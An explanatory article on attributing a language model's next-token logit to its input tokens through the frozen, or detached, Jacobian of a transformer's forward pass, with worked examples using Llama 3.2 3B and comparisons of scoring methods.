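# Input attribution in language models from the Jacobian of a frozen forward pass

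## What does it mean to freeze a forward pass and take its Jacobian?

Input attribution means working out how much each part of a model's input matters for a particular output. In a language model, the parts are tokens (words and word fragments), and the output is usually a prediction of the next token. The frozen Jacobian is one way to do this for transformers, the neural network design behind almost all large language models. If we fix certain internal quantities of a transformer at the values they took on a given text, the rest of the calculation is linear, and the output splits exactly into one term per input token. Each term is a matrix times the vector that represents the token, and the frozen Jacobian is the set of these matrices.

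A modern model has dozens of layers, each with many attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) say it is still hard to tell which earlier tokens most influence a prediction because there are so many layers and heads.

### One prompt through a transformer

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) uses the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" as a running example. (Marin is a county north of San Francisco, at one end of the Golden Gate Bridge.) Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, predicts "most" as the next word. The forward pass is the calculation that produces this prediction from the prompt.

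The prompt is split into seven tokens, and a beginning-of-text marker in front makes eight positions. The forward pass begins by looking up each token's embedding, a learned vector of 3,072 numbers. Each coordinate of this vector is called a channel. The embedding of "bridge" is the same in every sentence, so anything specific to the bridge in this prompt has to come from the layers that follow.

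The model has 28 layers. Each position has a vector that passes through them in order, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and in Llama a normalisation step comes before each. Normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries to keep its size within bounds, then multiplies each channel by a learned constant.

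Only attention moves information between positions. Each head multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at the final "the", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, and scales the results. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplied by an output matrix. Because Llama is a decoder-only model, no position can draw on later ones.

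Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head has two separable functions. Its queries and keys determine where information comes from and in what proportion, while its values and output matrix determine what information arrives. Freezing fixes the sources and proportions but lets the information itself vary with the input.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Llama's version, SwiGLU, multiplies its input x by two learned matrices W and Z, applies the Swish function to the first result, and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry to give Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx. The first factor acts as a gate, scaling each entry of the second. A third matrix then maps the product back to 3,072 channels.

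After the last layer and a final normalisation, the stream at the final "the" is the output vector y. The unembedding matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of y with a row is that token's logit, or raw score. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If w is the row for "most", the logit of "most" is the single number w·y. The aim of input attribution is to measure how much "bridge", "Marin" and the other input tokens mattered for that number.

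### What a Jacobian measures

Asking how much "Marin" mattered can mean asking how the logit would change if the embedding of "Marin" were slightly different, or what share of the current logit comes from "Marin". For a linear function, the answer to the first question also gives the answer to the second. In f(a, b) = 3a + 5b, f changes at a rate of 5 with b, and multiplying that rate by b gives 5b, the amount b adds to the total. A transformer is not linear, so the rate at which the logit changes with an embedding does not generally give that embedding's contribution in this way.

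The Jacobian answers the question about response. It extends the derivative to functions with many inputs and many outputs: a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, whose entries are the rates of change. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives the standard reading, that a Jacobian describes how a small perturbation of a function's input changes its output. For the Marin prompt there is one such matrix per token, J_i, with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Together they provide a linear approximation. If each embedding x_i shifts by a small vector δ_i, then

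y(x + δ) ≈ y(x) + J_0 δ_0 + J_1 δ_1 + … + J_7 δ_7.

The formula describes changes in y, so it does not imply that the products J_i x_i sum to y, and in a transformer they generally do not.

### Freezing a single number

Swish is simple enough to show the difference by hand. The function is Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762.

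Freezing the function x·sigmoid(x) at x = 2 means holding the sigmoid at 0.881 and letting only the other x vary. This leaves the linear function 0.881x, whose slope times the input is 0.881 × 2 = 1.762, the same as the original function's output. The ordinary derivative also includes how the sigmoid changes with x. It equals sigmoid(x) + x·sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)), which is 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091 at x = 2. Multiplying this by the input gives 2.182, which is 0.42 more than the output.

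| Input x | True Swish(x) | Frozen line at 2 | Ordinary tangent at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |

Both lines pass through the true value at x = 2. The frozen line also passes through the origin, so its slope times the input equals the whole output. The tangent follows the curve near x = 2, so it predicts small changes. When x rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, which matches the ordinary slope, while the frozen slope would give 0.088. For a larger move, down to x = 1, neither line gives the correct value.

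The two slopes can even differ in sign. At x = −2, the frozen slope is 0.119 and the ordinary slope is −0.091, because Swish is still falling there. A small increase in x makes the output more negative, so a forecast based on the frozen slope would have the wrong sign. Multiplying the frozen slope by x gives the output at that point, but predicting the effect of a small change in x requires the ordinary slope.

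### Freezing the whole pass

Elhage and colleagues describe freezing as a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run is ordinary and records the attention weights. The second run uses the recorded weights in place of those the model would compute. For a modern model, the first run must also record the denominators of the normalisation steps and the gate values Swish(Wx) in the feed-forward blocks. With all of these held constant, only additions and multiplications by fixed matrices remain between the embeddings and y.

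A single attention layer shows what the resulting matrices look like. Suppose a head at the final "the" gives "bridge" a weight of 0.3. With that weight fixed, the head adds 0.3·W_O W_V x to the stream, where x is the vector for "bridge" and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The layer's whole matrix from "bridge" to the final position is the sum of such products over all its heads. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) obtains its per-token blocks of the Jacobian in this way, by ignoring the dependence of the attention weights on the input. The matrix from a position to itself also includes the identity, since the stream carries the old vector forward. With many layers, one multiplies the matrices along each route from a token to the output and adds up the routes, and the total for token i is its frozen Jacobian, J_i^+. The output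 is then

y = J_0^+ x_0 + J_1^+ x_1 + … + J_7^+ x_7,

with an extra constant if the model's layers add fixed bias vectors, which Llama's do not. Golden, who calls J^+ the detached Jacobian, finds that the sum matches the real output to within the rounding error of the computer.

Freezing doesn't change the output on the original prompt, but it changes the output the model would give on other inputs, and therefore the derivatives. It doesn't require a second run, because libraries such as PyTorch have a "detach" operation that passes a number forward as usual but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. Detaching the attention weights, gates and denominators before computing the Jacobian gives the frozen Jacobian.

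Each J_i^+ multiplies only one token's embedding, but its entries depend on the entire prompt. Replacing "Marin" with "Oakland" also changes the matrix for "bridge", because it changes the attention weights and gates used to compute that matrix. The equation for y treats these weights and gates as fixed, which causes much of the dispute over what a token's term means.

The Jacobian lens is a different method, despite its similar name. It averages ordinary Jacobians over many tokens, whereas a frozen Jacobian is computed for one prompt. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class the lens among methods for decoding a model's intermediate representations.

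### Where the idea came from

The exact version of the idea predates its use on language models and first appeared in networks where nothing needs freezing. Many image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This is the same as multiplying the input x by a gate that is either 1 or 0. A tiny change in x almost never flips the gate, so freezing the gate leaves the slope unchanged. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), an essay that Golden co-wrote, credits an earlier paper on the "extended data Jacobian matrix" with the observation that the ordinary Jacobian times the input therefore reproduces the output in a ReLU network without additive constants.

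Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied networks that removed noise from photographs but failed badly at noise levels outside the training range. For any one image x, such a network computes Ax + b, where the matrix A and the constant b both depend on x. The failures coincided with a sharp growth in b. To fix them, the researchers removed every additive constant from the architecture. The networks then coped with unfamiliar noise levels, and their output was exactly Ax. This also made them interpretable, because each row of A lists the weight that every noisy pixel has in one cleaned pixel. As the noise increased, these weights spread over a wider area but still stopped at the edges of objects.

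Transformers lack this convenience because softmax, normalisation and smooth gates all vary continuously with the input. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic handled attention by freezing its weights. They studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and they ignored normalisation. Under those simplifications, fixing the attention weights makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

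Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, arrived at the same operation while working on attribution. A common method, gradient × input, multiplies each input by its ordinary derivative. They wanted its scores to add up to the output being explained, a property called conservation. They showed that attention heads and LayerNorm, a close relative of Llama's normalisation, both break conservation, and that the failure is more severe in LayerNorm. Doubling a vector before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, so the ordinary derivative in that direction is close to zero and the scores nearly vanish when propagated back through the layer. By their formula, with a variance of 1 and a typical stabilising constant of 0.00001 in the denominator, about one part in 100,000 of the total score remains. To restore conservation, they detached the attention weights and LayerNorm's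 denominators, and kept the ordinary gradient in the other layers. This also gave better explanations in most of their tests.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, froze attention and normalisation in larger models and replaced the feed-forward blocks, which remained nonlinear, with a trained substitute whose parts are easier to interpret. The substitute makes the links between those parts linear, but it requires a separate training run and introduces some reconstruction error. A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), aimed to explain why a head attends where it does, which the frozen attention weights had left out.

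Golden kept the original feed-forward blocks and froze their gates as well, which extended the exact decomposition to complete, unmodified models from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The first version of the work was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, and the later one rightly drops "locally". A bias-free ReLU network is piecewise linear, because a single matrix is valid throughout a region of neighbouring inputs. Golden describes the transformer as only "pointwise" linear. Its frozen Jacobian reproduces the output at the prompt where it was computed, but the matrices are already very different a short distance away in embedding space.

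## Why does the frozen Jacobian reproduce the output exactly?

Each nonlinear operation in a Llama-style transformer multiplies its input, or a fixed linear function of it, by something that depends on the input. Golden writes this as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix whose entries change with x. Freezing the operation at x̂, its input on the original prompt, replaces A(x) with the fixed matrix A(x̂), leaving the linear function A(x̂)x. When x = x̂, both functions compute A(x̂)x̂, so their outputs match exactly.

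A function can be written as A(x)x only if it returns zero for a zero input, because a matrix times zero is zero. Softmax doesn't meet this condition. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that it can have a non-zero output when all its inputs are zero, as if it contained a bias. Attention as a whole does have the form A(x)x, because the softmax weights multiply value vectors, which are linear in the input.

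### The frozen form of each operation

From here on, a hat marks a value recorded on the ordinary run.

In RMSNorm, Llama's normalisation, only the root mean square r is nonlinear. Replacing it with r̂ leaves a diagonal matrix whose entries are the learned gains g divided by r̂. LayerNorm, which older models such as GPT-2 use, also subtracts the mean. That subtraction is linear, so freezing the denominator is enough there too.

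When we fix the weight p_ij that position j gives to source position i, an attention head multiplies the input from position i by the matrix p̂_ij W_O W_V, as in the earlier example with a weight of 0.3. The query and key matrices affect the frozen model only by determining that weight.

Like Swish, GELU multiplies x by a smooth gate. In the approximate form that Google's Gemma 3 models use, the gate is ½(1 + tanh u), where u = √(2/π)(x + γx³) and γ is a small constant. Freezing either gate gives a slope equal to the output divided by the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass an output score backward through the layers, gives the same slope. As Arras and colleagues describe it, LRP passes the score of an activation's output unchanged to its input.

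SwiGLU is harder to make linear because both of its factors depend on x. The feed-forward block computes D(Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx), where the matrix D maps the product back to the residual stream. Freezing only the sigmoid inside Swish would leave Wx multiplied by Zx, which is quadratic in x. Golden freezes the entire factor Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary, although freezing Zx and the sigmoid instead would give a different matrix with the same output.

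| Operation | Ordinary form | What freezing fixes | Frozen matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | g ⊗ x / r(x) | r̂ | diag(g) / r̂ |
| Attention head, from i to j | p_ij(x) W_O W_V x_i | p̂_ij | p̂_ij W_O W_V |
| Swish | sigmoid(x) ⊗ x | sigmoid(x̂) | diag(sigmoid(x̂)) |
| GELU | ½(1 + tanh u(x)) ⊗ x | ½(1 + tanh u(x̂)) | diag(½(1 + tanh u(x̂))) |
| SwiGLU block | D(Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx) | Swish(Wx̂) | D diag(Swish(Wx̂)) Z |

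Without the last row, the output wouldn't split over tokens alone. ALTI-Logit, an earlier method that Arras and colleagues tested, freezes attention and normalisation but doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks back to their inputs, so its scores add up to the logit only if each block at the final position has its own term alongside the token terms.

### From single operations to a sum over paths

A transformer layer only chains and adds operations of this kind, and either combination gives another operation of the same kind. If one step computes A(x)x and the next multiplies its input z by B(z), freezing both matrices turns the pair into multiplication by the matrix product B̂Â. Adding two such operations adds their matrices.

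Let h_j be the residual stream at position j on entering a layer. The frozen attention block turns it into

h_j + Σ p̂_ij W_O W_V N̂_i h_i,

where N̂_i is the frozen normalisation at position i and the sum runs over all heads and all positions up to j. Writing k_j for this result, the frozen feed-forward block gives

k_j + D Ĝ_j Z M̂_j k_j,

where Ĝ_j holds the gate values and M̂_j is the layer's second normalisation.

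For the Marin prompt, we can stack the eight embeddings into one long vector X of 24,576 numbers. Let A_l and F_l be the frozen attention and feed-forward matrices of layer l acting on this long vector, and let N̂ be the final normalisation. The frozen model is then

Y = N̂ (I + F_28)(I + A_28) … (I + F_1)(I + A_1) X.

The rows of this product for the final "the" split into eight blocks of columns, one per token. These blocks are the matrices J_0^+ to J_7^+. Multiplying each block by its token's embedding and adding the results gives y.

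Multiplying out the brackets turns each matrix into a sum of terms. Each term takes either the identity or the block from every bracket, so it describes one path from the embeddings to the output, passing through some blocks and skipping the rest. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, and their toy models had few enough terms to study. Llama 3.2 3B has 56 brackets and therefore about 7 × 10^16 terms. Counting its 24 heads per layer separately raises the number to about 4 × 10^47, even before we distinguish the positions each path visits. Multiplying the matrices in order adds up all the terms without listing them.

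The simplest path skips every block and carries the embedding of the final "the" straight to the last normalisation. A path from "bridge" has to use attention at least once, and can use it several times. Suppose a head in layer 5 carries information from "bridge" to "Marin" with weight 0.2, and a head in layer 20 carries it from there to the final "the" with weight 0.3. Without any steps in between, that path contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 times the product of the value, output and normalisation matrices along the way. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. "Bridge" can therefore have a large matrix even if no head at the final position attends to it.

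An early head can also change where a later head attends by changing its queries or keys. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of composition because it doesn't reduce to moving information along a path. In the frozen model, the recorded weight p̂_ij already includes this effect, and no path in the sum represents it.

### The term that freezing drops

The ordinary Jacobian allows A(x) to change along with x. If y = A(x)x, the product rule gives, for output channel a and input channel b,

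∂y_a/∂x_b = A_ab(x) + Σ_c (∂A_ac/∂x_b) x_c.

The ordinary Jacobian is J = J^+ + E, where J^+ is the frozen Jacobian and E comes from the change in A with x. Freezing drops E. Since J^+x = y, multiplying J by x gives Jx = y + Ex, so the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output only when Ex is zero.

Jx is the rate at which the output changes when the whole input is scaled up, for instance from x to 1.01x. If doubling the input doubles the output, as in a ReLU network without biases, then Jx = y and Ex is zero. In RMSNorm, by contrast, doubling the input does not change the output.

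For x = (3, 4), with both gains equal to 1 and no stabilising constant, the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.536, so the output is (0.849, 1.131). The frozen Jacobian has 1/3.536 = 0.283 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0.849, 1.131) again. The ordinary Jacobian has the rows (0.181, −0.136) and (−0.136, 0.102). Its product with (3, 4) is (0, 0), because lengthening the vector doesn't change its normalised version.

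The two matrices differ only along the vector itself. For a small step at right angles to it, in the direction (4, −3), both give a change of 0.283 times the step. RMSNorm normally cancels any change in the vector's length, and freezing removes that cancellation.

Ali and colleagues prove the corresponding result for LayerNorm as their Proposition 3.2. Let R denote a gradient × input score, for any output that depends on the layer. The scores before and after the layer then satisfy

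ΣR(x_i) = (1 − Var(x) / (ε + Var(x))) ΣR(y_i),

where Var(x) is the variance of the entries and ε is the small stabilising constant in the denominator. Their proof treats the layer as two steps. Subtracting the mean keeps the total score unchanged, and the division then multiplies it by the factor in brackets. With ε at zero the factor is zero, as in the example above. Ali and colleagues call this loss "relevance collapse".

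Attention has a milder problem, which is the subject of their Proposition 3.1. Let x_i be the vectors a head reads from, x′_j the vectors that supply its queries, y_j its outputs, q_ij the raw attention scores before softmax and f the output being explained. If the x_i and the raw scores both average to zero under the attention weights, then

ΣR(x_i) + ΣR(x′_j) = ΣR(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(q_j, x)·∂f/∂y_j.

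Cov_j is the covariance between raw scores and source vectors, weighted by how much position j attends to each source. It appears because larger key inputs scale up all the raw scores, which shifts attention toward the tokens that already scored highest and moves the head's output toward their vectors. Larger query inputs have the same effect, which accounts for the factor of 2. Since the raw scores are computed from the source vectors, Ali and colleagues expect the covariance to be non-zero in practice. Freezing the attention weights removes the covariance term and gives the query side a score of exactly zero.

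In SwiGLU, multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input overestimates the output. For example, a single hidden unit with Wx = 2 and Zx = 1 outputs Swish(2) = 1.76. Multiplying the frozen Jacobian by the input also gives 1.76. The ordinary product adds 2.18 for the change in the gate, giving 3.94, more than double the true output.

For the whole model, we can differentiate y = ΣJ_k^+ x_k while letting the matrices change with the prompt. The ordinary Jacobian of token i is then

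J_i = J_i^+ + Σ_k (∂J_k^+/∂x_i) x_k.

The sum runs over every token k because changing one embedding can alter the matrices of all the others. If "Marin" makes the final position attend more strongly to "bridge", the ordinary Jacobian of "Marin" includes this effect, but its frozen Jacobian does not. With the frozen Jacobian, the extra attention appears only as a larger matrix for "bridge".

The formula also explains why the ordinary Jacobian fails so badly on a complete transformer. Summing J_i x_i over all tokens gives the rate at which y changes when all the embeddings are scaled up together. The final RMSNorm produces y and, before applying its gains, gives every vector the same length, about 55 for 3,072 channels. When a vector's length is fixed, its rate of change is perpendicular to it. If we ignore the gains and the tiny stabilising constant, the sum is therefore perpendicular to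 the output it is supposed to reproduce.

Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two transformers, one that classified the sentiment of film reviews and one that recognised handwritten digits. They compared each output score with the sum of its attributions. With ordinary gradients, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. Freezing attention and LayerNorm brought the sums close to the outputs in both models. The researchers say the small remaining gaps come from bias terms.

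### Biases, positions and routers

Biases are the one common component that prevents an exact split over tokens. A linear layer with a bias computes Wx + b, so the frozen model becomes y = ΣJ_i^+ x_i + c. The constant c is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the frozen matrices that follow it, so c varies from prompt to prompt even though the biases don't. Biases in the queries, keys or gates don't enter c, because the frozen attention weights and gates already include their effects.

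One can treat c as the contribution of an extra input. Elhage and colleagues note that a model without biases can imitate one that has them if one of its channels always equals 1. The contributions then add up to the output again, but none of c is assigned to the words. Arras and colleagues test their code by setting all biases to zero and checking that the token scores add up to the logit exactly.

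*DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same kind of freezing to trace circuits in a diffusion model with separate image and text streams. It keeps the bias in the value projection and adds a recorded remainder to each frozen attention block, so that the block matches the original output to floating-point precision. It also replaces the feed-forward blocks with trained substitutes and again adds the remainder. Adding a remainder can make any substitute exact at one input, however inaccurate it is at others, but Golden's matrices reproduce the output without one.

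Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned position vector to each token embedding before the first layer, so each token's term has one part for the word and one for its position. Ali and colleagues use the combined vector as the input, which credits both parts to the token. Counting only the word embedding would leave the position part as a remainder.

Llama uses rotary positions, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation affects only the attention weights, so freezing those weights fully accounts for it. *RoVE* (2026) likewise notes that rotary positions make a head's attention pattern depend on the distance between tokens, while its value-output matrix stays fixed. *RoVE* proposes rotating the values as well, which turns W_O W_V into W_O R_δ W_V for tokens at distance δ. Since R_δ depends on the distance and not on the embeddings,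 the operation stays linear and needs no additional freezing.

Some newer models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, normalise each query and key before taking their dot product. These normalisations affect the output only through the attention weights, so their denominators don't matter once the weights are held constant. A normalisation applied to the values would need its denominator frozen separately, because the information carried by the values passes through it.

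Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, and a router selects a few for each token and computes a weight s_e for each selected expert e. Freezing the selection, the weights and the gates inside the experts reduces the block to the matrix Σ ŝ_e D_e Ĝ_e Z_e, summed over the selected experts. A tiny change in the input rarely alters the selection, so the selection alone would cause little trouble even for the ordinary derivative, but the weights vary continuously with the input. The exactness argument covers these models, although Golden's test included only models with ordinary feed-forward blocks.

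### Golden's reconstruction test

Golden tested the equation on the Marin prompt. In the October 2025 journal version, he compares the reconstructed output vector with the real one, entry by entry, for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 4B. The appendix adds results for a distilled DeepSeek model, Phi 4 Mini, Ministral 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In double precision, which stores numbers to about 16 significant digits, the error vector was less than 10^−13 times as long as the output vector. The reconstruction from the ordinary Jacobian was far from the real vector.

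In the May 2025 preprint, the error was about 10^−6 in single precision and 10^−3 in half precision. Rounding would produce this increase, whereas an error in the method itself would stay about the same size at any precision.

Since the algebra guarantees the match, the test mainly checks the implementation. If the code failed to detach one denominator or gate, the Jacobian would include part of the term that should have been dropped, and the sum would differ noticeably from the output. Golden also reports accurate reconstructions for the output of each layer and of its attention and feed-forward blocks, which makes it less likely that mistakes are cancelling each other out.

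The two-number RMSNorm shows why equality holds only at the input used to compute the frozen values. Applying the frozen matrix from (3, 4) to (3, 5) gives (0.849, 1.414), while the true output is (0.728, 1.213). Raising the second number increases the denominator and so reduces the first output, but the frozen matrix leaves the first output unchanged. A linear estimate using the ordinary Jacobian at (3, 4) includes the effect of the larger denominator and gives (0.713, 1.233), which is much closer.

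In a language model, even adding a token at the end changes the frozen values. Golden had Llama 3.2 3B generate text from the beginning-of-text marker alone, and it produced "The", then a space, then "201". The marker's embedding was identical at all three steps, but its frozen matrix differed each time.

Golden argues that poor accuracy at nearby inputs matters less for language models, because real prompts contain only embeddings from the vocabulary, and the points between them correspond to no text. That is a fair reason not to worry about infinitesimal shifts, but replacing a word moves the input to a different point in embedding space, where the matrices frozen for the original prompt no longer apply.

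## How are scores for tokens and channels defined and computed?

To compare "bridge" with "Marin" in the Marin prompt, we have to reduce each token's frozen Jacobian, a matrix with millions of entries, to a single number. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which token ranks as most important.

### From a matrix to a score

The contribution score of token i is w·J_i^+ x_i, where w is the target direction, such as the unembedding row of "most". The vector J_i^+ x_i is the token's term in the sum for y, and its dot product with w is that term's contribution to the logit. A negative score means the token's term lowers the logit. Apart from bias terms, the scores add up to w·y, and the score of a phrase is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

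The multiplication can also start from the other side. Let g_i = w·J_i^+, a vector with one entry per channel. It is the gradient of the logit with respect to the embedding of token i in the frozen model. With d channels, the contribution is

g_i·x_i = g_i1 x_i1 + g_i2 x_i2 + … + g_id x_id.

Each product on the right is the contribution of one channel of one token. For the Marin prompt, this splits a single logit into 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 signed numbers.

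The score is gradient × input, computed with the frozen gradient instead of the ordinary one. With the ordinary gradient, the product is only approximate, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes it as a first-order estimate of the effect of varying the input. Researchers still use it because it takes little compute. *ABLE* (2026), for example, compares language models by their gradient × input scores for the tokens of the same questions. In the frozen model the estimate is exact, so setting x_i to zero while keeping all the frozen values unchanged lowers the target by g_i·x_i.

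Without a target, a token's score is the length of its term, ‖J_i^+ x_i‖, which measures how much the token adds to y in any direction. These lengths don't add up to the length of y, because the terms can partly cancel. For example, the terms (5, 0) and (−4, 0) have lengths 5 and 4, but their sum has length 1.

The sensitivity score leaves out the embedding and uses only the length of the gradient, ‖w·J_i‖ or ‖w·J_i^+‖. Liu and colleagues, who use the ordinary Jacobian, prove that this length measures how much a small shift in the embedding can change the target. A small shift δ changes the target by about (w·J_i)·δ. For a given length of δ, this change is largest when δ points along the gradient, so a small shift of length ε can change the target by at most about ε‖w·J_i‖.

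Some researchers add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of taking its length. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) lists this version alongside gradient × input. Arras and colleagues try both the absolute sum and the squared length. Unlike the plain length, both can be added up over the tokens of a word.

A matrix norm uses neither the target nor the embedding. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so its square adds up the squared sensitivities of every output channel. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* uses such norms to measure token influence, and checks whether summing the attention heads' matrices before taking the norm gives a different result from summing their individual norms. The two results would differ greatly if the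 heads tended to cancel each other. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the heads' matrices are close to orthogonal, so they neither cancel nor reinforce each other systematically. The sum of sixteen orthogonal matrices of norm 1 has norm 4, while their norms sum to 16.

For channels, Golden measures the lengths of single rows and columns of J_i^+. A row's length is the sensitivity of one output channel, and a column's length shows how strongly one input channel moves the whole output vector. Like the other norms, these lengths leave out the channel's actual value in the token's embedding.

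### Two tokens in opposite order

Suppose a frozen model has two tokens, A and B, two channels and the target direction w = (1, 0). Token A has the embedding (1, 1) and a matrix with rows (4, −3) and (0, 4). Token B has the embedding (2, 1) and a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −2). Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding gives the terms (1, 4) for A and (3, 0) for B. They sum to the output vector (4, 4), and the target is its dot product with w, which is 4.

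| Score | Formula | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | w·J_i^+ x_i | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution by channel | g_i1 x_i1, g_i2 x_i2 | 4, −3 | 2, 1 |
| Length of the term | ‖J_i^+ x_i‖ | 4.12 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | ‖w·J_i^+‖ | 5 | 1.41 |
| Frobenius norm | ‖J_i^+‖ | 6.40 | 2.65 |

B contributes three times as much as A, but every other single-number score in the table ranks A above B. A's term is longer than B's because most of it points in a direction that doesn't affect the target. A's sensitivity is high because its two channels have large gradients, but the products of those gradients with A's embedding nearly cancel.

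A token's contribution equals its sensitivity times the length of its embedding x_i times the cosine of the angle between x_i and its gradient g_i. The cosine is 0.14 for A and 0.95 for B. A token whose embedding is almost perpendicular to its gradient contributes little, even if the target is very sensitive to it.

Contribution measures how much of the 4 comes from a token's term. If we scale the token's embedding up by 10% in the frozen model, the target rises by 0.1 for A and by 0.3 for B. Sensitivity measures how far a small change to the token could move the target. Shifting the embedding by a length of 0.1 in the direction with the largest effect moves the target by 0.5 for A and by 0.14 for B.

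Contributions require the frozen Jacobian, because otherwise they don't add up to the output. The ordinary Jacobian is better for measuring sensitivity, because the frozen slope can have the wrong sign, as in the Swish example at x = −2.

Papers use the name "gradient × input" for different scores. *ABLE* takes the dot product, which is signed. Liu and colleagues include a baseline called Input × Gradient, but they take the length of the vector of channel products. In the example, this length is 5 for A and 2.24 for B, which reverses their order by contribution. Results for that baseline are therefore weak evidence about signed contributions.

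### Choosing the target

The simplest target is the logit of one word, with w equal to its unembedding row. However, two models that make identical predictions can have different contribution scores for the same word. If we add the same vector u to every row of the unembedding matrix, every logit rises by u·y, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but each token's contribution changes by u·J_i^+ x_i.

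The difference between two logits avoids this because u cancels. Yin and Neubig (2022) proposed it in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* to explain why a model predicts one word instead of another, which they call the foil. For the Marin prompt, a natural foil for "most" is "only", the word that Qwen 3 14B predicts. The target direction is then the row for "most" minus the row for "only". A token that adds 2 to both logits contributes 2 to the logit of "most" but nothing to the difference. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities.

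Contributions to the difference are the contributions to "most" minus those to "only". For sensitivities, one has to subtract the two gradients before taking the length, as Yin and Neubig do. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) applies the same contrast to LRP, and Arras and colleagues use it to explain the choice between singular and plural verb forms.

The log-probability of a word is another common target. *ABLE* uses it for multiple-choice answers, adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an option. Unlike a logit, a log-probability isn't linear in y. Its gradient with respect to y is the word's unembedding row minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. If we use this gradient as w with the frozen Jacobian, the contributions add up to the word's logit minus the probability-weighted average logit. This sum equals the log-probability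 plus the entropy of the prediction, so it equals the log-probability alone only when the model is certain.

### Targets for the whole distribution

Sometimes no single word is the right thing to explain. For example, a translation can often continue in several acceptable ways, and a model forecasting a series of numbers may spread its probability over twenty neighbouring values. Liu and colleagues propose three target directions, two of which don't depend on a chosen word. For each direction v, their score is the sensitivity ‖v·J_i‖, computed with the ordinary Jacobian.

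| Method | Direction v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | w, the unembedding row of a word | The logit of that word |
| Fisher Scope | u_1, the leading eigenvector of F | The whole predicted distribution |
| Temperature Scope | y / ‖y‖ | How sharply the distribution peaks |

The matrix F in Fisher Scope is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the predicted probabilities change as y moves. With W as the unembedding matrix and p as the vector of predicted probabilities, it is

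F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

This is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows when we draw words with their predicted probabilities. Its leading eigenvector u_1 is the direction in which the rows of the likely words differ most. If only two words have non-negligible probability, u_1 points along the difference between their rows, and Fisher Scope gives the same ranking as a contrast between those two words. With more candidates, it computes a contrast without requiring the user to name a foil.

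Liu and colleagues arrive at u_1 by asking how much a small random change in one embedding alters the prediction. They measure the alteration by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't go below zero, so its gradient there is zero too, and an ordinary gradient method would find no influence at all. The first term that doesn't vanish is quadratic:

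KL ≈ ½ δᵀ J_iᵀ F J_i δ.

The average of this over all directions of a small shift of fixed length is proportional to Σ_k λ_k ‖u_k·J_i‖², where λ_k and u_k are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of F. Fisher Scope keeps only the k = 1 term. In tests with Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 passages, the first eigenvalue made up about 37% of the sum of all eigenvalues on average, and the first ten about 65%. Using a single direction therefore omits much of the total, but adding more directions barely improved the scores in an ablation test.

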